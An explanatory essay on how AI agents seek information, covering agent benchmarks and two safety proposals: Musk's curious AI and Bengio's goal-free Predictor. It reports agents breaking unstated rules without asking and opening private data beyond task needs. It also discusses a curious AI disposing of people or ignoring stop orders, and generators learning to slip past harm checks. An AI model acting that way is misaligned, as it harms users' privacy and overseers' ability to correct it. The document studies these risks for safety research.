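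Rewarding confidence directly carries a different risk. Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a Qwen2.5-14B agent to summarise medical databases and based part of its reward on its confidence in its own summary. They warn that a fixed weight on this part throughout training could discourage the agent from exploring the data early on, so they also tried introducing it later. The trained agent made many more correct claims, but it was also rewarded for working code and factual coverage, so the gain can't be attributed to the confidence reward alone.

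### Asking or guessing

An agent with unclear instructions can ask the person who wrote them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents do this. They removed or blurred the goal, context or constraints (the rules about what the agent may do) in 48 computer tasks. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses (the software that manages its context and tools), for 20,160 runs in total.

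Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the effect answers would have had. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instructions.

| What the instructions left out | Task completed | Completed within the rules | Estimate if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|
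| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The zero in the last row is partly due to the design, because an agent with no sign of a missing rule has no reason to ask about it. Runs where the instructions mentioned a restriction unclearly are a fairer test. Agents broke the intended rules in 53% of those runs, and answering their questions would have raised the success rate only from 33.7% to an estimated 36.8%, because the agents rarely asked.

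When these agents were unsure whether an action was permitted, they usually finished the task without asking. This is worrying for oversight, because that kind of doubt should lead a machine to ask.

How often agents asked questions also depended on the harness. In one called NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Rates also varied between two earlier studies that used incomplete office tasks from the same benchmark, TheAgentCompany. In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 52%, 23% and 0% for the same three models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically asked their first question 43% and 50% of the way through their work, by which time they could have done a lot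 of work based on a wrong guess.

Agents did better when they got answers to their questions. In another set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on all of the original versions. On the incomplete versions, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of tasks when it had no way to ask questions, and on 78% when it could ask.

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks fewer questions when answering them is a greater burden on the person being asked. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was waiting to answer its questions or that the user was a busy executive. The benefit in the table is the increase in the average share of each task completed, compared with having no one to ask.

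| Person available | Questions in 300 runs | Benefit from being able to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |
| User busy with other work, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

With the executive, the agent asked fewer than half as many questions as with the supervisor but kept about two-thirds of the benefit. It must have dropped mostly the less useful questions, as a good planner would. But the prompts also told it not to guess when working with the supervisor, and to interrupt the executive only to prevent a factual failure. The agent may have just followed these instructions. A better test would tell the agent only how much a question burdens the user and let it decide whether to ask.

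Training can make agents more selective about what they ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask about details that affect a programming task and that the user can supply. The model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

### Collecting more than the task needs

Agents that ask too few questions may still read more data than they need. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,182 invented office tasks, each of which they could complete without seeing certain sensitive data. In one task, the agent needs two laboratory results and can request either those two fields alone or the whole patient record, which includes a home address and a national identity number.

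All ten models collected unnecessary sensitive data in some cases. The rate was 7% for Llama-3.2-3B, 21% for GPT-5.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks generally collected more, although GPT-5.1 had a high completion rate and a fairly modest collection rate. A privacy instruction reduced the collection rate to 12% for GPT-5.1 and 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

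An agent can behave this way without having a drive for information. It can request the whole record as easily as two fields, and an ideal planner never expects information it can get without extra effort to make its task harder. If its objective gives privacy no weight, it has no reason to choose the narrower request. Zhang and colleagues also count data as unnecessary if it would only help to confirm an answer, though a careful planner might well want such data.

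*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to distinguishing a drive to access private information from indifference about which source to use. In each of its 55 tasks, the agent needs one personal fact, such as the terminal where the user's flight will arrive. It can ask the user, check a public page or open a private account, and all three give the same answer. Five open-weight models opened the private source in 30% of successful runs on average, rising to 45% when the user was unavailable.

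An agent that picked one of the three sources at random would open the private one 33% of the time, or 50% if it could not ask the user. The models averaged slightly below these figures, so they show little sign of favoring private data and only a weak tendency to avoid it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b seemed much more careful, opening the private source 10% of the time, but this rose to 42% when it could not ask the user, so its restraint depended largely on having that option.

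An instruction to protect privacy barely changed the average. Labels showing how intrusive each source was reduced it to 23%, and adding the instruction reduced it to 15%. The agents evidently needed to be told both to protect privacy and which sources were intrusive. Even with both, some still opened private accounts for a fact they could have found on a public page.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* gives more direct evidence against a general drive for information. This 2026 study placed solutions in the agents' working environments and found that agents regularly discovered them but failed to use them. It concludes that current agents look for information they expect to need but seldom change their plans when they find something unexpected. In this respect they are more like open-loop planners than curious ones.

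### Predictions that remain untested

These experiments test whether agents choose informative questions, ask less when asking carries a penalty, and stop when more evidence isn't worth gathering. They mostly don't test the theory's more worrying predictions.

According to the off-switch analysis, a machine will defer only if a refusal would change its mind. Testing this would require varying both the agent's confidence and the human's reliability, and checking whether the agent accepts a refusal. Neither AM-Bench nor LHAW tested this, because nobody replied to the agent in AM-Bench, and the simulated user in LHAW supplied missing facts but had no veto. LHAW's runs were also independent, so they can't show whether an agent would, like Mentee, consult people less as it learned what they wanted.

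The agents worked in simulated or isolated settings, where a mistake lowered a score but did no lasting damage. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would take an irreversible action to learn from it. The experiments also did not test whether an agent would mislead or pressure people in order to learn their preferences.

Researchers could test for curiosity quite easily by offering an agent a fact with no bearing on its task, like the coin under the cup, in exchange for a small part of its reward. An agent that understood the offer and kept accepting it would show a desire for information that its task could not explain.

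## Two opposed proposals: a maximally curious AI and a predictor without goals

Elon Musk has proposed building an AI that wants information for its own sake, and relying on its curiosity to keep people safe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed the opposite, an AI that predicts what will happen but has no preference about what happens or what it learns. Both proposals are meant to avoid writing human morality into a machine as a goal.

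### Musk's argument

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he described a plan to build a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI, which he said would be the safest kind (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, quotes Musk's objections to programming morality into an AI instead. Somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and Musk worried that the AI might flip to the opposite of what it was taught.

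Musk restated the idea in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (2026). A critical commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), quotes him at length. He said he did not think people would stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, though its makers could try to give it the right values. He expected an AI that wanted to understand the universe to want humanity to continue, because it would also want to understand where humanity will go. If people can't control the AI, their protection depends entirely on its curiosity.

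The argument needs three premises:

1. Designers can make curiosity the AI's final goal.
2. The AI will find people among the most interesting things there are, and will go on finding them so.
3. An AI that finds people interesting will keep them alive and leave them free.

### Can designers make curiosity the goal?

Alexander objects that training is too imprecise to select one exact goal. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose an AI is rewarded for uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by destroying the solar system, because empty space contains little to know. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children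 because children would make the world more complicated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same objection in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, using xAI's model Grok as an example. xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried changing the instructions and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. The episode is good evidence that xAI could not reliably control what Grok said. It is weaker evidence about final goals, because the company was adjusting a prompt, not trying to train the model to have a lasting desire.

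Musk's supporters can reply that this problem affects every goal, as Alexander accepts. They can add that curiosity has an advantage over morality because people can define it formally. The KL knowledge-seeking agent has an exact formula for its goal, ignores random noise, and gains nothing by fooling itself.

But that formula measures information in bits and doesn't favour facts about people. A fact about gravel counts as much as a fact about a friendship if it rules out as many possible worlds. For the AI to find things interesting in the way Musk does, designers would have to teach it human tastes, which is the same kind of problem as teaching it human morality. A supporter therefore has to choose between curiosity that designers can define exactly and curiosity that favours people.

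### Would people stay interesting?

Musk compares people with rocks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* argues that the proper comparison is with everything else an AI powerful enough to decide humanity's fate could do with the same resources. Musk said robots would be less interesting than people because they are all the same, but an AI that valued variety could build different robots. Alexander wonders whether the AI would prefer sentient lizard-people, at least after studying humans for a thousand years.

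The best argument that a maximally curious AI would preserve humanity is that people keep changing, so it would never run out of things to learn about them. But the weather also keeps changing, and the AI may be able to create its own surprises with fewer resources than it takes to keep a civilisation running.

An AI looking for general laws would also need surprisingly few people. Suppose it wants to know the average of some human trait, such as how much sleep people need. The trait follows a bell curve, and the AI starts out about as uncertain of the average as the trait varies between individuals. Measuring $n$ people then gives it

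$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+n)$$

bits of information about the average. The first thousand people provide 5.0 bits. Measuring all eight billion people would raise the total only to 16.4 bits, so each further thousand adds almost nothing.

An AI that was curious about every individual would need to study everyone, but perhaps only once. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all living people, get rid of them as an inconvenience, and run simulations from the scans.

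### Would an interested AI leave people alive and free?

Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it could satisfy its curiosity and move on. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally created colonies of contented rats, then gone back to experiments that were less pleasant for the rats. Yudkowsky and Soares add that happy, healthy, free people are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

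A supporter could answer that a good observer avoids disturbing what it studies, because people kept in tanks would mostly show how people behave in captivity. Destroying humanity would also be irreversible, and the ideal knowledge-seeker avoids actions that cut it off from future learning. These considerations give a curious AI a reason to keep some people alive and undisturbed, at least until it has learned enough or made adequate copies of them.

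An AI's curiosity is a poor reason to expect it to leave everybody free, because observation can't answer every question. An AI that wanted to know whether hunger makes people cruel could wait for a famine, but famines often come with war, disease or bad government, which might explain the cruelty instead. It would learn more by starving some randomly chosen towns and feeding others. A human researcher would refuse to do this because it would harm the people in the towns, but curiosity alone gives an AI no reason to avoid that harm.

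In the 2026 interview, Musk suggested adding a value besides curiosity, saying he would tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness. If that worked, people's safety would depend more on the added value than on curiosity, and xAI would again have to choose a value and get the AI to adopt it.

A mistake with a maximally curious AI would also be hard to correct. Alexander notes that Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious, and order it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI whose final goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey the order to stop. He adds that developers can find faults in obedient AIs while the AIs are still weak, because people use them for ordinary work. It is less clear how a maximally curious AI would be useful for such work, so developers might not have the same chance to find its faults early.

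### An AI that predicts but does not choose

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world without acting on it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of its central part, the Predictor. The second paper sets out requirements that a working system would have to meet, but does not report training one.

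The Predictor receives a statement $y$ and some context $x$, and estimates how likely the statement is to be true:

$$Q(y\mid x)\;\approx\;P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n)$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's answer, $P_0$ is a prior, and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records. The target $P_n$ is the answer that exact Bayesian updating would give.

Before training, software labels every record as either an established fact or something that somebody said. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a record that its author made this claim. The Predictor has to explain why the author made it, and must always consider the claim being true as one possible explanation. A user can then ask whether the Earth is flat and get a probability, instead of an imitation of what a person might say. The labels are also meant to keep the Predictor from copying goals that people express in text, such as a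 wish to survive. It should treat such a wish as a fact about the person who wrote it.

### Consequence-invariant training

Training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. To see why this matters, suppose the public consults a predictor about a struggling bank (the numbers here are invented). If the predictor announces a chance of collapse above 50%, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 95% chance of collapsing. If it announces a lower chance, the bank has a 20% chance of collapsing.

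Forecasts of 95% and 20% would both be accurate once released, but the first leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the bank and the second leaves 0.72. If developers asked only for accuracy and kept whichever version of the predictor made the smallest errors after release, they would favour one that causes banks to collapse.

Bengio and colleagues prevent this by having developers judge versions only on the fixed dataset. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a program outside the Predictor, called the scaffold, chooses among them. It must follow explicit rules that people have audited, such as preferring the forecast least likely to lead to harm.

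The formal definition uses symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be any way of exchanging possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor with its answers exchanged to match. Each step of training must then be as likely to turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$ as to turn $Q$ into $Q'$, for any predictor $Q'$. The training objective $J$ must also give $Q$ and $\sigma Q$ the same score:

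$$J(\sigma Q)=J(Q)$$

If two futures are equally probable given everything in the past, training therefore can't favour a predictor for bringing about one of them.

The exact Bayesian answer $P_n$ has the same symmetry, and the 2026 paper gives an example of what this rules out. A number starts near zero and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor's forecast is between 25% and 75%, the chance of moving up equals that forecast, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting "probably up" below 10 and "probably down" above it. A symmetric predictor can't do this, because it must treat −5 as the mirror image of 5. But it could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't rule out all steering.

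### Why the Predictor has no stake in what it learns next

The training objective is zero when the Predictor's answers match $P_n$, however uncertain those answers are. If somebody asks about the coin under the cup, the Predictor gets a perfect score for answering 50%, and lifting the cup would not improve that score. Any new observation would go into a larger dataset for a later training run.

The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't easily carry out a plan over many of them. This makes it very different from an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that such an AI might try to make the world more predictable.

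### How the system would choose experiments

A scientist also has to find things out. The 2025 proposal divides this work into a cycle:

1. The Scientist AI considers many theories that could explain the existing data, and gives each a probability.
2. A separate network, the experiment generator, proposes experiments. It favours those with the highest expected information gain about which theory is right.
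3. The Scientist AI estimates how likely each proposal is to cause harm, and screens out the dangerous or unethical ones.
4. People carry out or simulate the experiments, and the results join the data for the next cycle.

For example, suppose the system is trying to determine whether a machine is sturdy or fragile, and assigns each a probability of 50%. The table shows three possible experiments, with invented probabilities.

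| Experiment | Chance of breakdown if sturdy | Chance of breakdown if fragile | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it for one hour | 10% | 30% | 0.05 bits |
| Run it for five hours | 41% | 83% | 0.14 bits |
| Run it at double speed with the safety cover off | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

If the generator proposes experiments in proportion to their information gain, it will propose the dangerous one about 74% of the time. After the harm check removes that one, the generator will propose the five-hour run about 75% of the time. The generator's score doesn't penalize injuring somebody, so safety depends on the check.

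Calculating the information gain of every possible experiment would take too long, so Bengio and colleagues would train another network to estimate it from simulated results. The system samples an experiment $e$, a theory $\theta$, and a result $o$ that the theory might produce. The network's training target is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(o\mid \theta, e)}{P(o\mid e)}$$

Under the fragile theory, a breakdown in the double-speed test gives 0.85 and no breakdown gives −2.32. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is the experiment's information gain, 0.53. The results are simulated, so the generator can learn to propose good experiments without earning rewards for anything that happens in the real world.

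The 2026 paper describes a harm check for the Predictor's own answers. Let $H$ be a harmful event that people want to avoid. The scaffold withholds an answer if

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid \text{withhold}) \;\ge\; \alpha$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\alpha$ is a limit that designers choose. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, for example, adds 2.3 to this measure.

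Limiting how much each answer can raise the risk of harm does not limit the total increase. If 50 answers each added 0.1 to the log-odds of harm and their effects added up, they would raise a 0.1% chance of harm to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would also have to control the risk from the whole sequence of answers.

### When the system may use tools

The system could also look things up in a database, run a simulation or execute code. The 2026 paper permits this on three conditions:

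- Using the tool reduces the approximation error on the current question, which is the gap between the Predictor's answer and $P_n$.
- The result reaches the Predictor only as information to take into account. Software must first label any imported document in the same way as the training data.
- The tool use doesn't train the Predictor to steer the world through its requests.

If a trained component chooses which tools to use, designers must define its success as improving the objective $J$, never as producing some effect in the world.

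A calculator clearly qualifies, because it helps the Predictor work out what its existing evidence implies. A web search is harder to classify, because a new document adds evidence. A physical experiment adds evidence and also changes the world, so it fits better in the research cycle, where people decide whether to run it.

### Does the split remove the drive or relocate it?

The split removes the drive for information from the Predictor, but much of it reappears in the experiment generator, because the generator's training favours nearly the same quantity that the KL knowledge-seeking agent maximises.

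But its curiosity is much safer than the kind Musk proposes. The generator counts only information about the theories under study, so it would ignore a coin that has no bearing on them. It proposes experiments but doesn't carry them out, and it gets no reward from real results, so its training gives it no reason to resist being switched off. People run the experiments, much as the mentor-guided agent leaves its exploring to somebody else.

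The highest-scoring experiment might still involve tampering with a measuring instrument or manipulating the people under study. Bengio and colleagues recognise that an AI designing real experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information. They suggest excluding experiments that involve tampering and having the AI plan as if its own computations lay outside the world it was studying. Designers would still have to recognise what counts as tampering.

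The harm check will also make mistakes. If it misses one dangerous experiment in 1,000 and the generator proposes 5,000 dangerous ones, about five will get through. A generator that learned which proposals the check accepts could get many more through. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio compares this to a jailbreak, in which a clever system finds the questions that a guardrail answers wrongly. He would train the guardrail together with the part that chooses actions, and keep that part away from cases where the guardrail is unsure.

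How far the drive to seek information returns depends mainly on who completes the cycle of prediction and experiment. If people choose each experiment, the system stops whenever they do. If software chooses the experiments, runs them and feeds the results back to the Predictor, the whole system becomes a planner that seeks information, even though the Predictor itself still has no goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent when its Predictor is not.

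Giving the system a task also brings back the instrumental drive. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans an agentic version, which would ask the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely. Suppose a treatment plan that starts with a blood test has an 80% chance of curing a patient, and one without the test has a 60% chance. The system would prefer the plan with the test, although nobody rewarded it for curiosity. If a plan that included secretly reading other patients' records had an 85% chance, the system would prefer that one, unless the question it asked about safety covered privacy.

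The design therefore moves the drive to a place where people can inspect it, limit it and switch it off. Provided someone does inspect it, this is much better than leaving it hidden in the weights of a single network.

### Does good science need active inquiry?

The 2026 paper considers the objection that a passive predictor would lose to rivals that run experiments, ask targeted questions and adapt to what they find. The objection also has a scientific basis. If people who sleep badly tend to be anxious, records alone may not be enough to tell whether poor sleep causes anxiety or anxiety causes poor sleep. An experiment that improves some people's sleep could help settle the question.

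Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can be active without the Predictor being an agent. People or audited code can search for information and run experiments, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. The Predictor can also learn from records of earlier experiments and tool use to predict the results of new ones.

This reply makes a convincing case that the system can do good science, but a less convincing case that it can do so quickly. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely theories, and each experiment can test any group of them at once. Testing theories one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, while experiments that each eliminate half the remaining theories take ten. The generator can find those ten, so the split keeps the main benefit of choosing experiments well. But if people take a day to approve each experiment, approval adds ten days to the project.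 Developers in a race would be tempted to hand the approvals to software, and safety would then depend on that software.

### What the 2026 proof covers

The main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the harm check would raise the log-odds of the harmful event $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with never answering any question. The theorem groups possible Predictors into bands with similar values of the training objective. At every step of training,

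$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\; R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply that share within a band. If the share were one in a trillion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

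The proof is short because it only adds up the bands. Showing that the two numbers are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer arguments for it but no proof. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so any concentration on them would be accidental.

They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

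The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, but the figure depends heavily on whether they are. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 wrongly treated a common phrase as proof that a conversation was safe, and this caused all 10,000 mistakes. The dangerous share would then be one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands. Such a search could show that a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too low, but could not prove that it is right.

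The theorem concerns harm from unintended goals inside a single Predictor. It does not cover:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- dangers that the available data do not reveal
- people who deliberately misuse the Predictor
- questions written to trick it
- several Predictors interacting
- agents built around a Predictor

An automated research system would belong to the last group, so the theorem does not show that its search for information would be safe. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can provide guarantees for an agentic version, but the 2026 paper leaves safety cases for such agents to future work.
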